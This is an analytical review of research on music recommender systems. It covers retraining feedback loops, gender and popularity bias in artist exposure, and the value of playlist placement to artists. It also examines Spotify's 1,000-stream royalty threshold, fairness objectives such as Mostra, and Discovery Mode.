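Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users to isolate the effect of retraining. When they trained each system only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than ideal recommendations would have made them, and then the effect faded. When they retrained at every step, every system except random choice made users' choices more alike than the ideal, and the effect kept growing without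 making users better off.

Matrix factorisation methods such as ALS made users about as similar to one another as a system that matched items by their content did, but they distributed consumption less equally across items. Two recommenders can therefore make listeners about equally similar but affect artists differently. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulated online shopping and found that retraining broadened what each person bought, but with most systems it concentrated total purchases on fewer products.

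For the gap between women and men, θ can be close to zero. In the Last.fm data that Ferraro's team used in 2021, ALS recommended women at almost the same rate as people had played them. If it kept doing so, retraining would barely change women's share of the log.

Bauer and Ferraro (2023), in *Strategies for Mitigating Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, found similar stability when they ran ALS for 20 rounds on a different Last.fm dataset, with 220,444 listeners. Women's share of the recommendations and the average position of the first woman hardly changed. But the number of different artists in listeners' top tens dropped quickly in the first three rounds before levelling off, a change that tracking only women's share would not reveal.

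### Moving men down the list

In their 2021 study, Ferraro and colleagues tried to make the loop work in women's favour. Their simulation repeated four steps for 20 rounds:

1. ALS ranks artists for each listener.
2. A re-ranking step moves every man down by λ places, which lets women below them move up.
3. Every listener plays all ten artists at the top of the new list.
4. The simulation adds those plays to the log and retrains ALS.

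A woman overtakes a man if she was fewer than λ places below him. Suppose the only women near the top of a listener's list are at ranks 5 and 12. With λ = 7, the man ranked first is treated as if he were eighth, so the woman at rank 5 moves to first. The woman at rank 12 rises to sixth and pushes the man who was tenth out of the top ten. Women's share of the top ten rises from 10% to 20%.

The cost is a less accurate list. The researchers measured it by comparing nDCG in each round with that of ALS without re-ranking.

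| λ | Rise in women's share, compared with past listening | Average loss of nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Shown only on a graph | 2.2% |
| 7 | Almost 2 percentage points | 4.9% |
| 10 | Shown only on a graph | 6.7% |
| 20 | More than 6 percentage points | 15.0% |

At both λ = 7 and λ = 20, nDCG fell by about 2.5% for each percentage point added to women's share of the recommendations. Even at the strongest setting, women received a little under a third of the recommendations. Ferraro and colleagues thought λ = 7 struck a good balance, partly because the musicians they interviewed wanted change to be gradual so that listeners would not leave.

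Changing the top of a list lowers nDCG a lot because nDCG gives those positions the most weight. In Bauer and Ferraro's simulation, moving just one woman to the top of each list reduced nDCG by 13%. As in other offline tests, part of this loss may come from discoveries that listeners would welcome but the test counts as mistakes.

Over the rounds, the re-ranking step had fewer artists to move because ALS itself had started to recommend more women. This is encouraging, but it follows largely from step 3. The simulated listeners play every woman who moves up the list, however poorly she matches their taste, so the loss of accuracy never affects what they play. Real listeners would ignore some of these recommendations, so their plays would do less to raise women in ALS's rankings.

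### Do listeners' choices matter?

Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024), in *It’s Not You, It’s Me*, made the simulated listeners less obedient. They compared four models of how a person responds to ten recommended artists:

| Model | What the listener does | Average plays |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Plays all ten | 10 |
| Random | Plays each artist with a 50% chance | 5 |
| Inspection and abandonment | Goes down the list, plays each artist with a 50% chance, and has a 30% chance of stopping after each one | About 1.6 |
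| Biased | Does the same, but is 10% more likely to play men | Slightly more |

The researchers combined these models with ALS, BPR and several re-ranking methods, and ran each combination for five rounds. The data covered 78,021 Last.fm listeners and 187,471 artists, about 22% of them women. Re-ranking had a large effect on women's exposure, while the choice model had very little. Moving men down seven places raised women's rank-discounted exposure the most.

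Without re-ranking, ALS showed almost no change over the five rounds, and BPR fluctuated without a clear trend. Both gave women less exposure than men and concentrated that exposure on a smaller fraction of the women.

So a feedback loop can preserve a gap without widening it. If barriers elsewhere in the industry fell and more people became willing to listen to music by women, a system trained on old plays could still slow the change. The simulations can't show whether this happens, because the simulated listeners' attitudes never change.

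The comparison between re-ranking and listeners' choices was also uneven, because re-ranking changes every list directly, while listeners' choices can affect later lists only through retraining, and ALS barely responded to retraining in five rounds. None of the four models of listeners' choices accounts for taste. A simulated metal fan is as likely to play a folk singer as a metal band at the same rank, unless the biased model favours one of them for being male. The study shows that ALS's gender balance depends little on which of these four models is used, but real listeners' preferences could still affect it a great deal.

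The 2024 paper also misdescribes earlier research by Epps-Darling and colleagues. They only observed what people played on Spotify, without increasing women's share of its algorithmic recommendations, and they disclaimed any conclusion about cause. The paper presents their research as a field study in which increasing that share led people to choose more music by women.

### When niche listeners leave

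The simulations above keep the same listeners from start to finish. On a real service, people who get bad recommendations may use it less, and the recommender then has less data about people like them. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) models this process mathematically.

The model has two groups of listeners, one with popular taste and one with niche taste. When a listener visits, the recommender guesses their group from a list of numbers describing them. A correct guess makes people in that group more likely to visit again, and a wrong guess makes them less likely. The recommender relearns quickly from whoever visits, while listeners change their habits slowly.

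Niche listeners start to drift away when

p α₁ S > (1 − p) α₋₁ N

- p is the share of listeners with popular taste.
- α₁ and α₋₁ are the rates at which popular and niche listeners visit.
- S measures how far the two groups' average characteristics point in the same direction.
- N measures how pronounced the niche group's average characteristics are. Both S and N include an adjustment for variation among listeners.

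The left side represents the popular group's pull on the recommender and the right side the niche group's. If S stays negative, the two groups are easy to tell apart, and the model predicts that both will stay. If S is positive, niche listeners drift away once p is above a threshold:

p* = α₋₁N / (α₁S + α₋₁N)

If S is half of N and both groups visit equally often, the threshold is two-thirds, so a popular group of 60% does no harm. If niche listeners start visiting half as often while S and N stay the same, the threshold drops to one-half. The same 60% is then enough to drive niche listeners away, and each visit they stop making lowers the threshold further.

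In the full model, S and N also change as people join and leave. Niche listeners leave for good only if the threshold does not rise again as they leave. Both groups can also stay when S is positive, if the balance between them is within a certain range and some other conditions hold.

The popular group doesn't need to be a majority. In one of the paper's simulations, each group made up half of the listeners and the threshold began at 0.532. Both groups visited more often at first, but the threshold fell to 0.49 as their visiting rates changed, and the niche listeners eventually left.

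The researchers, two of whom work at Amazon Music, then used logs of about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service. They counted someone as having left after 30 days without activity. Close to half of the listeners who mostly played niche music left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. When the researchers fitted their model to the logs, the fitted values met the conditions for losing niche listeners, and those listeners left in a simulation that used these values.

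Shashidhar and colleagues overstate this result when they call it concrete evidence that their model captures bias in real systems. They ran the model forward from the fitted values and did not observe the service losing its niche listeners through this process. The difference in departures could have other causes. For instance, people who play only a few songs are more likely to be classed as niche listeners by chance, and they may also be more likely to leave.

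The paper uses "popularity bias" to mean that niche listeners leave, and it does not measure artists' exposure. The two are connected because little-known artists depend on these listeners. In Kowald's Last.fm results, the least mainstream listeners got the least accurate predictions, which makes the first step of the process plausible for music.

### How closed is the loop on a real service?

In Ferraro's simulations, every new play comes from a recommendation, but on a real service many plays do not. Suppose, for artists A and B again, that recommendations produce a fraction r of all plays and the rest split evenly between the two. If A leads and the leader gets every recommendation, A's share settles at (1 + r)/2. With r = 0.14, the share of algorithmic playlists and radio in Schnidman's Spotify sample, A would end up with 57% of plays instead of nearly all.

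That figure is probably too low for a real service with the same r. People who discover A through a recommendation may later search for A, and the Music Lab results suggest that early success attracts listeners in other ways too. Chaney and colleagues mixed new items into their recommendations to simulate discovery elsewhere, and retraining still made users more alike.

Ferraro's simulations also have a fixed catalogue, whereas real services keep adding new songs. New releases can displace old hits, but they start with no plays. Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Loop*, note that even a new song by an artist the listener already follows has this disadvantage, because the system has no record of anyone enjoying it.

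The researchers, who work at Google, studied the YouTube Music homepage, where a ranking model trains continuously on the past four weeks of data. Training only on recent data stops an early lead from counting forever, but it wouldn't help artist B. Once B's 9 plays were more than four weeks old, the model would have no evidence that anyone liked B.

They tested six ways of helping new or unfamiliar music on YouTube Music, each for two weeks with millions of daily visitors. One raised the scores of recent releases after the model had calculated them. Ferraro's simulation made a similar adjustment by moving male artists down a finished list, and retraining reinforced the change, but on YouTube Music the learning loop neutralised it.

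The listeners may explain the difference. Simulated listeners play everything, but real visitors probably played unfamiliar releases less often than old favourites, and the model could learn from that. However, the two cases are not fully comparable, because women's music is not necessarily unfamiliar, and a boost for female artists might survive retraining better than one for new releases. The model was also too large to train separately on the data from each test, so the experiment can't show how it would have adapted if every visitor had received the change.

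Another method corrected the model for people's tendency to click more on items near the top of the page. It made popular items less dominant and increased diversity, but it did not lead people to discover more music. The largest gain for new releases came from exploration, which gives more weight to items whose appeal the model is unsure about. Exploration reduced either engagement or diversity, depending on the version. In the example with two artists, it would give B some slots despite A's lead, and the service could then find out that listeners like B just as much.

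## What does lost exposure cost artists?

When a recommender passes over an artist, the artist first loses streams, then the royalties on them, and perhaps later the fans who would have bought a ticket or played the next release. Researchers have measured lost streams best, mainly for playlists that show everyone the same songs, because outsiders can see when songs are added and removed. They can't see how often a personalised mix or an autoplay queue included a song. This gap is serious because Spotify told artists that more than half of new artist discoveries in October 2023 happened in programmed playlists, with over a quarter coming from its mixes, radio and autoplay.

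The money is harder to follow, because artists' contracts with rightsholders are private. Evidence on careers is thinner still.

### What a place on a big playlist is worth

Songs on popular playlists get more streams than other songs, but editors choose songs they expect to do well, so a simple comparison exaggerates the playlists' effect. *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) uses four methods to isolate the effect of Spotify playlists in 2017.

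Researchers compared each song's streams just before and just after it joined Today's Top Hits, an editorial playlist with 18.5 million followers, and did the same when it left. Kane Brown's "What Ifs" gained roughly 100,000 U.S. streams a day when editors added it in October 2017, and lost about as many when they removed it four weeks later. On average, a place on the playlist added about 260,000 streams a day worldwide. Many songs were already gaining streams when they joined, but the comparison covers only three days, so that trend had little time to affect the results.

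The Global Top 50 automatically lists the most-streamed songs from a day or two earlier. Streams usually fall by about 2% from one rank to the next, but they fall by about 6% between song 50 and song 51 because song 51 just misses the list.

The third method uses New Music Friday, whose national versions often rank the same song differently. Songs ranked first on a country's list were over 80 percentage points more likely than songs ranked 50th to reach that country's daily top 200. When Aguiar and Waldfogel compared each song only with itself in other countries, the gap shrank to just under 50 points. In the same comparison, the advantage was about 18 points for tenth place and 4 for twentieth.

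| Place | Extra streams | Value at $6 to $8.40 per 1,000 streams |
|---|---|---|
| Viva Latino, average stay | 50 million | $303,000–$424,000 |
| Today's Top Hits, average stay | 19 million | $116,000–$163,000 |
| First place on the US New Music Friday | 14 million | $84,000–$117,000 |
| RapCaviar, average stay | 10 million | $60,000–$84,000 |
| Global Top 50, average stay | 3 million | $18,000–$25,000 |

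The New Music Friday results were similar for artists who released their first recording that year, so a high place on the list can help launch an unknown artist. The benefit of a top-five place lasted at least 100 days, long after the song had left the list.

Editors might still rank a song higher in the countries where they know it will appeal. Aguiar and Waldfogel's fourth method tries to avoid this problem by using differences in rank that come from the size of each country's music market. Bigger markets have more domestic songs, which push foreign songs down the playlist for reasons unrelated to their appeal. This method gave a similar but much less precise estimate. It is also weakened by the fact that domestic songs that crowd foreign ones out of the playlist can also crowd them out of the country's top 200.

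The dollar figures measure what a song gains from getting one of a few very valuable playlist places. Most artists left off Today's Top Hits had no realistic chance of joining it, so they did not lose $116,000. The gains are also partly other artists' losses, since a song that joins a list of 50 displaces another and pro rata payment divides a shared pool.

For the same reason, editors can move money between groups of artists by changing which songs they promote. Aguiar (2025) reports that the independent-label share of Spotify's new-music promotion rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020. Aguiar says this helps explain why major labels' share of Spotify's royalties reportedly fell over the same period.

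### Ordinary playlists and smaller artists

Most playlists are far smaller than Today's Top Hits. *Driving Music Demand in the Age of Streaming* (Wlömert, Papies and van Heerde, 2025) studied 200,455 cases in which a song was added to a playlist and later removed. It compared each song's streams with those of a similar song that wasn't added. Being on the playlist raised a song's global streams by 8.5% on average, and streams stayed about 4% higher after the song was removed.

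Suppose a song would get 100,000 streams in each of two 90-day periods without being on a playlist, and the service pays $0.006 per stream. The song would earn $600 per period. If it spends the first period on an average playlist, it gains 8,500 streams, worth $51. In the second period, after it leaves the playlist, it gains another 4,000, worth $24. An artist whose contract passes on a fifth of the extra $75 would get $15.

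The effect of playlists varies widely around that average. In UNSW BusinessThink's *How playlists shape music streaming revenue and demand*, an article from van Heerde's university, the most-followed fifth of playlists raised streams by 21.6%, while the least-followed fifth didn't raise them at all. In the researchers' simulations, a place on one of the most-followed playlists was worth about $1,997 over 90 days, or about 333,000 extra streams at $0.006 each. For this to be a 21.6% increase, the song must already have been getting about 1.5 million streams in 90 days. A song with 10,000 streams would gain about $13 from the same percentage increase.

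In *Editorial recommendation and emerging artists' highlighting on Spotify*, Laqueyrerie and M'Barki (2025) studied playlists run by Spotify and the major labels in France from October 2021 to September 2024. They counted artists as emerging for their first two years. Joining a playlist raised streams by a similar percentage for emerging and established artists, and leaving one lowered streams by a similar percentage for both. But established artists gained more streams and money because they started with larger audiences.

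Wlömert and colleagues found that songs with the least previous playlist exposure gained 14.6%, while those with the most gained 3.4%. These results don't necessarily conflict with the other study's, because the two studies divide songs differently. A new single by a famous singer, for example, has little playlist exposure but doesn't come from an emerging artist. A 3.4% gain also adds more streams than a 14.6% gain if the song starts with more than about four times as many.

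In the French data, emerging artists also appeared lower on playlists, on less popular playlists and for less time. Their presence fell over the three years on the playlists of every type of curator. Laqueyrerie and M'Barki call this a persistent popularity bias. But the lower placement could partly reflect lower demand, and the decline could have causes other than editors' taste, such as a change in how many promising artists were starting out.

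Wlömert and colleagues also found a trade-off between immediate plays and lasting listeners. Songs that had often appeared alongside a playlist's other songs gained 12.4% while listed, compared with 3.9% for those that had done so least. After removal, the worse-fitting songs kept a gain about twice as large as that of the closer-fitting songs. A recommender trained on immediate plays would tend to choose the closer fits. If personalised playlists work the same way, it would give artists the kind of exposure least likely to win them lasting listeners.

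### From streams to a career

What new listeners do after discovering an artist may matter more to that artist than the streaming royalties. *Playlist-Induced Spillovers*, by Doremus, Kretschman and colleagues, compared emerging independent artists whom Spotify's editors had featured with similar artists who were not featured. It used data from the tool that lets artists pitch songs to those editors. The featured artists got more streams and were more likely to go on tour.

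This is the most direct evidence on careers, but matching accounts only for differences the researchers could observe. An artist with a good live reputation or an ambitious manager might be more likely both to impress an editor and to tour.

Aguiar and Waldfogel looked for effects outside Spotify and found none. The 82 songs they followed ranked lower on the iTunes download chart after joining Today's Top Hits. But these songs were already well known, and people who can stream a song have less reason to buy it. The result therefore doesn't rule out benefits for newcomers or for ticket sales.

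Some musicians doubt that playlist listeners become fans. In *Amplifying Artists’ Voices* (Dinnissen and Bauer, 2023), a Dutch dance artist described colleagues with huge play counts on Spotify who got no bookings and had no followers on social media. Several artists blamed listeners who leave a playlist on shuffle in the background and never look up who is playing. A service that counts every 30-second play equally would not distinguish these listeners from devoted fans.

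### The 1,000-stream rule

Payment rules can magnify a difference in exposure. Under ordinary pro rata payment, a track with 10% fewer streams earns about 10% less. But Spotify no longer pays recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months, so a small difference in streams near that threshold can determine whether a track earns any.

A new track that gets 80 streams a month collects 960 a year, so it never reaches the 1,000 it needs to earn royalties on Spotify. A new track that gets 90 a month passes 1,000 in its twelfth month. It then earns royalties on all of that month's streams but none from earlier months, as Music Business Worldwide's *Here’s exactly how Spotify’s new 1,000 annual streams royalty policy works* explains. At $0.006 per stream, it misses out on $5.94 over its first eleven months and then earns 54 cents a month. Tracks also need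 a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify does not disclose, to prevent gaming, according to its *Track monetization eligibility* page.

At that rate, an artist can lose no more than about $6 a year on any one track. But the rule applies to each track separately, so an artist with 50 tracks that each get 900 streams a year loses $270, while an artist with the same 45,000 streams on one track loses nothing.

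Spotify's *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties* (2024) defends the policy by pointing out that 99.5% of streams go to tracks above the threshold and that the total paid out does not change. Removing the other 0.5% raises everyone else's royalties by about 0.5%, or $50 for a rightsholder who was earning $10,000. Spotify also argues that many of the small sums never reached artists. The distributor DistroKid, for example, did not let artists withdraw less than $5.35 when ABC News covered the policy. This is a good argument about an artist with one obscure track, but it doesn't apply to an artist whose 50 tracks together earned $270, which is well above that minimum.

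In CREATe's *Spotify New Streaming Threshold* (2023), Kenny Barr notes that Spotify shares out the money withheld from songs below the 1,000-stream threshold pro rata. Most of it must therefore go to rightsholders who already have the most streams. The Bulgarian trade group ANMIP argues that the threshold hurts small markets such as Bulgaria and Serbia most, according to Complete Music Update's *Artists from South East Europe at risk of cultural erasure*. That is plausible, because a song in Bulgarian has a much smaller pool of likely listeners than a song in English but must reach the same number of streams.

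*Sound Bias* makes the stronger claim that the rule changed who gets heard. The study used 42,000 observations of artists over 21 months, adjusted for growth in Spotify's audience, to compare artists of different sizes and career stages before and after the rule. It also tested for jumps at cut-offs and traced how the changes developed over time. For artists with 10,000 to 100,000 listeners, growth in market share dropped by 20%. Nearly all the gains went to artists who were already on the rise.

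A group's share can keep rising even when its growth drops. If the share had been growing by 10% a year, a 20% drop in growth would leave it growing by 8%.

It is also unclear why the rule would hurt these artists. An artist with 10,000 listeners will often have songs that pass 1,000 streams a year, so the rule should have left much of their income alone or slightly raised it. *Sound Bias* attributes the change to gradual "algorithmic recalibration", but its evidence is artists' results, which can't show what the algorithm did. Spotify applied the rule to everyone at once, so the study had to compare groups of artists that might have been growing at different rates anyway. The case that the rule magnifies differences in pay rests on simple arithmetic and is much stronger than the case that it changed exposure.

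### Income, control and opacity

Musicians complain about pay, about having no say in how services present their music, and about not knowing why a service ignores them. For *What is fair?* (2021), Ferraro, Serra and Bauer interviewed nine artists, seven men and two women, between December 2019 and March 2020. Most were from Uruguay or Spain. Dinnissen and Bauer held 14 interviews with 17 artists in the Netherlands in early 2022. Neither sample represents musicians in general, and interviews can't show how much income a recommender cost someone, but they are better evidence of what artists care about.

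**Income** is the complaint the playlist studies address. One of Ferraro and colleagues' interviewees called what services pay absurd, and another saw an upper class and a lower class of musicians with no middle class. Several thought services reinforce the gap by recommending what people already play. A Spanish singer-songwriter described being stuck in a circle until someone pays for promotion.

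Lack of **control** can be a problem even for artists who get plenty of exposure from a recommender. A Uruguayan musician objected that the automatic "radio" based on his band included bands he rejects ideologically. His profile also put ten-year-old songs above the latest album because they had the most plays. Higher royalties would fix neither problem. Most of the Dutch artists wanted some say over which of their songs a service recommends and to whom. Some would promote their newest work and others their biggest hits. One pointed out that artists would have to be marketing experts to use such controls well.

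Artists find it hard to respond to lost exposure when they can't tell how recommenders work. One Dutch artist described trying random things with "no idea why it works and why it doesn't". The Uruguayan musician, whose band is one of the country's largest, couldn't tell whether its absence from many playlists was the service's decision or the band's own mistake. Industry professionals in *Looking at the FAccTs* (Dinnissen, Saccardi and colleagues, 2023) also found recommenders opaque and hard to control.

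Artists disagree about how services should use their power. Ferraro and colleagues report that all nine of their interviewees opposed steering listeners towards particular genres but favoured promoting women until listening was balanced. They say everyone raised the shortage of women in response to a question that did not mention gender. But the question printed in their paper does mention it, and their count of topics shows that one of the nine made no remarks about gender balance. So the agreement may have been less spontaneous and less complete than the paper suggests.

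In seven interviews the Dutch artists wanted services to promote women and non-binary artists, in five they opposed choosing music by gender, and in two they were undecided. One undecided woman objected that women are not "some kind of helpless children". In both studies, artists generally wanted services to recommend more little-known music, although some of the Dutch artists added that many listeners don't want to hear it and that not all new music deserves to be recommended.

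### Telling artists why nobody heard them

Services have put much more effort into explaining recommendations to listeners than to artists, but researchers have begun to work on explanations for artists. In *(De)Composing the Algorithm*, Michalewicz, Dinnissen and colleagues studied what artists want to know about recommenders and whether explaining how the systems work makes them seem more transparent.

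In *Why didn't more people see it?*, Varasteh and Burke (2026) tried to explain a song's total exposure. They trained three recommenders on data from 24,631 Last.fm listeners and counted how many listeners got each of 6,584 songs in their top ten recommendations. Then they trained another model to predict that number from facts about the song and its audience. This model accounted for 87–88% of the variation in exposure between songs.

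For two of the recommenders, VAE and BPR, the most useful fact was how many people had already played the song. For the third, a neural network called NCF, it mattered more whether listeners had played related songs and whether people with similar histories had played this one. The song's energy, its release year and whether it was instrumental made almost no difference. Those three are the only facts in the model that Varasteh and Burke classify as under an artist's or label's control.

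The 87–88% figure probably makes the explanations look better than they are. Several of the facts describe the listeners who were recommended the song, and the researchers set these facts to zero for songs that were recommended to no one. The second model could therefore use the zeros to identify songs with no exposure. Varasteh and Burke deny that this is circular, partly because one of these facts contributed almost nothing, but any one of them is enough to identify those songs. Popularity, which does not have this problem, explained 60–70% of the variation for VAE and BPR by itself.

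A song's low exposure reflects its lack of past plays and is weak evidence of its quality. Knowing this might relieve an artist, but it is not much help in getting more plays.

*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) suggests a simpler kind of transparency, which is to tell artists how often the service recommended their songs and how that compares with similar artists. Suppose two songs each have 100 programmed streams, but the service recommended the first 150 times and the second 10,000 times. The first artist has found willing listeners and needs more exposure, while the second has had the exposure and most people skipped the song. Neither artist can tell which situation they are in from stream counts alone.

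## Did the services leave artists out of the objective?

The ALS objective does not account for what happens to artists, but Spotify's researchers have considered it. In 2018 they published a way to score recommendations for fairness to artists, and a system they described in 2022 has a separate term for emerging artists. Neither publication shows that Spotify used those terms in its live service. The signal Spotify openly offers artists is Discovery Mode, which favours songs whose rightsholders accept a lower royalty.

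### Scoring a set of songs for fairness

Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Fair Marketplace*, tried to balance a set's relevance to the listener against its fairness to artists of different popularity. They sorted artists on Spotify into ten equal-sized bins by popularity, according to *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020). The fairness of a set of songs s is

ψ(s) = Σᵢ √nᵢ

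where nᵢ is the number of tracks in the set by artists from bin i. Because of the square root, each further track from the same bin adds less. Ten tracks from a single bin score about 3.2, while one track from each of the ten bins scores 10.

This measure rewards a mix of popularity levels, which isn't quite the same as helping little-known artists. Ten tracks split evenly between the two most popular bins score 4.5, the same as ten split evenly between the two least popular. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* also notes that the measure ignores how popular each bin was to begin with, and proposes an alternative that compares a group's exposure with its popularity in past data rather than with an equal share.

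*Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, describes three rules that Mehrotra and colleagues used to combine fairness, ψ, with relevance, φ. Suppose a service can offer a listener one of two sets of ten tracks. Set A has a relevance of 0.80, and all its tracks come from one bin. Set B has a relevance of 0.72, with two tracks from each of five bins. Dividing ψ by 10 to put it on a scale similar to φ gives A a fairness of 0.32 and B 0.71.

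- **Weighted sum.** The service picks the set with the highest (1 − β)φ + βψ. It picks B if β is above about 0.17.
- **Lottery.** With probability β the service picks the fairest set, and otherwise the most relevant one. With β = 0.2, the listener gets B a fifth of the time.
- **Minimum relevance.** The service picks the fairest set with a relevance of at least β. It picks B if the minimum is 0.70 and A if the minimum is 0.75.

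With the weighted sum, a large enough gain in fairness can outweigh a large loss of relevance. A minimum level of relevance prevents that, but any relevance above the minimum adds nothing to the objective.

Because some listeners want one particular artist and others enjoy a wider mix, Mehrotra and colleagues also adapted the lottery to each listener, based on how much that person's satisfaction differed between relevant sets and fair ones. This keeps the loss of satisfaction small, although lesser-known artists would then mainly reach people who already tolerate variety.

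Mehrotra and colleagues report a substantial improvement in fairness "without noticeable decline in user satisfaction". Their evaluation was counterfactual, meaning they estimated what each rule would have achieved without switching listeners to it.

### A system with four aims

Bugliarello, Mehrotra and colleagues (2022), in *Mostra*, designed a system that puts the songs of a radio-style session in order. Three of the four researchers worked at Spotify, and the fourth did part of the work as an intern there. Their system, Mostra, has four aims:

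- **Satisfaction:** the listener streams the track instead of skipping it.
- **Exposure:** the track is by an emerging artist, for example one whose popularity is in the middle half of all artists.
- **Discovery:** the listener has never played anything by the artist.
- **Boost:** the service wants to promote the track for strategic reasons, such as honouring an artist or following a trend.

Under the example definition of an emerging artist, the least popular quarter of artists would not qualify for help.

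In a sample of 100 million Spotify sessions, the share of tracks by emerging artists did not correlate with satisfaction. Listeners were less satisfied with sessions that had more discoveries. So they seem to mind unfamiliar artists more than moderately popular ones. But Spotify's existing recommender had helped choose these tracks, and it may have picked emerging artists who suited each listener.

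Mostra first predicts satisfaction, r, for every available track. For each place in the list, it discards any track whose prediction falls short of the best available one by a fraction ε or more. It then scores the remaining tracks by

score = r + (1/n) Σⱼ √mⱼ

where n is the place in the list and mⱼ is the number of tracks so far, including this one, that serve aim j. The sum covers exposure, discovery and boost. (The full method also keeps several partial lists and compares them as it goes.)

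Suppose track A has a predicted satisfaction of 0.80 and serves no other aim, while track B has 0.77 and is by an emerging artist. With ε = 0.01, only A stays in, because B is almost 4% worse. With ε = 0.05, both stay in, and B ranks first with a score of 1.77 to A's 0.80. The bonus is so large compared with the predictions that ε is the main protection for listeners.

Tracks by emerging artists also compete for the bonus with tracks the service itself wants to boost. If the first nine tracks include four by emerging artists and no boosted tracks, a fifth such track by an emerging artist adds 0.02 to the score, while a first boosted track adds 0.10.

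The researchers tested Mostra on logs from 10 million users. The table shows nDCG for the top five places, as a percentage, for each aim. SetRank and SetTRM2GRU are trained only to predict satisfaction, while MO-LTR is trained on the sum of all four aims.

| System | Satisfaction | Exposure | Discovery | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetRank | 68.8 | 45.6 | 17.0 | 29.0 |
| SetTRM2GRU | 68.2 | 51.3 | 21.5 | 27.7 |
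| Mostra, ε = 0.01 | 69.6 | 46.6 | 16.8 | 31.1 |
| Mostra, ε = 0.05 | 67.7 | 51.1 | 21.1 | 36.8 |
| Mostra, ε = 0.10 | 66.3 | 53.9 | 24.0 | 39.8 |
| MO-LTR | 53.7 | 70.1 | 48.8 | 40.4 |

With ε = 0.05, Mostra scores 1.6% lower than SetRank on satisfaction but 12% higher on exposure, 24% higher on discovery and 27% higher on boost. With ε = 0.01, satisfaction rises slightly and emerging artists gain only 2%. The paper's text also reports a 10% gain in discovery with higher satisfaction, but no Mostra setting in its results table achieves both.

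SetTRM2GRU has no term for artists, yet it matches Mostra with ε = 0.05 on exposure and discovery and does slightly better on satisfaction. Mostra is clearly better only at promoting the songs the service wants to promote. Bugliarello and colleagues reasonably rejected SetTRM2GRU as too slow for a large live service. Still, the comparison suggests that the choice of prediction model can matter as much to emerging artists as an explicit term for them.

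The test also only reordered tracks already in a listener's session, so artists whom Spotify had not selected for that session could gain nothing.

The paper reports no live experiment and does not say that Spotify adopted Mostra. It does say that labels for all four aims were available to the recommender and that editors supplied some of them. This is evidence that Spotify could have included emerging artists in its ranking, and that some of its staff wanted to. The weight that emerging artists get in the live service, if any, is unknown.

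### Paying for a place with a lower royalty

Discovery Mode lets artists influence the ranking in a way that directly benefits Spotify. An artist or label chooses songs to prioritise, and Spotify adds that choice as a signal to the algorithms behind its personalised playlists. In return, Spotify pays a lower royalty on plays that result from the promotion (Gambato and Sandrini, 2025, *Dance to My Tune!*). It pays the usual rate if a listener searches for the same song.

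Spotify does not publish its ranking formula, so this example uses an invented one in which enrolment raises a song's score by 10%.

| Song | Predicted chance of a play | Score if only C enrols | Score if all three enrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.480 | 0.528 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

If only C enrols, it overtakes B, and the listener gets a slightly worse recommendation in second place. If all three enrol, the order goes back to what it was, but all three rightsholders earn less per play.

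This can create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each artist does better by enrolling whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if nobody had enrolled. Suppose artists X and Y compete for 100,000 recommended streams at $0.006 each. They split the streams equally if both or neither enrol, and an artist who enrols alone gets three-quarters. Spotify keeps 30% of the royalties on enrolled songs.

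| | Y stays out | Y enrols |
|---|---|---|
| **X stays out** | X $300, Y $300 | X $150, Y $315 |
| **X enrols** | X $315, Y $150 | X $210, Y $210 |

Enrolling earns X $15 more if Y stays out and $60 more if Y enrols. Both therefore enrol and lose $90 each, and Spotify keeps the $180.

The dilemma depends on the size of the boost. With a 30% cut, enrolling alone earns an artist more only if it raises their recommended streams by more than 43%. If enrolling alone gave an artist 68% of the streams instead of 75%, neither artist would gain by enrolling first, but each would gain by following the other.

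The example leaves out the main reason an artist might want to enrol, which is to gain listeners who come back. If promotion leads people to search for the artist later, those plays earn the full rate, and the discount works like an advertising budget. Artists pay nothing in advance, so those without money for marketing can take part. Discovery Mode could also help correct recommenders' tendency to underrate songs with few plays, because boosting a song can reveal that people like it.

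Spotify describes enrolment as a way for artists and labels to identify their priority songs, which fits this defence. But anyone who accepts the discounted royalty can send that signal, and an established label can enrol a song even if the system already has evidence that listeners like it. Once many competing songs enrol, each gains less from the boost, though its royalty is still reduced.

Gambato and Sandrini use a theoretical model of one service and two competing labels. Listeners can choose songs themselves, which takes effort, or let the service play music in the background. The service gains by promoting whichever label's music costs it less, but if it promotes that music too heavily, listeners put more effort into choosing and will pay less for a subscription.

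In this model, Discovery Mode can benefit both the service and the cheaper label if the service would not otherwise have favoured that label. If the service already favoured it, the label may accept a lower royalty just to stop its rival from buying the advantage, and so pay for promotion it used to get free. In both cases, listeners spend more effort correcting their recommendations, which makes the market less efficient.

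Gambato and Sandrini suspect that the harmful case in their model is the realistic one, because earlier research suggests that services favoured some suppliers before Discovery Mode existed. They did not measure what happened to artists who enrolled.

### The listeners' lawsuit

Critics compare Discovery Mode to payola, the practice of secretly paying radio stations to play songs. In November 2025, a subscriber named Genevieve Capolongo sued Spotify in federal court in New York on behalf of listeners across the United States. The complaint, *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025), accuses the company of reviving pay-for-play "in a modern, algorithmic form". Capolongo subscribed to get recommendations that matched a taste for music outside the mainstream, but says Spotify kept pushing major-label artists such as Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber.

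Capolongo sued Spotify for deceptive practices, false advertising, fraudulent inducement and unjust enrichment. All four claims concerned what Spotify led listeners to believe, so winning would not have established that artists lost money.

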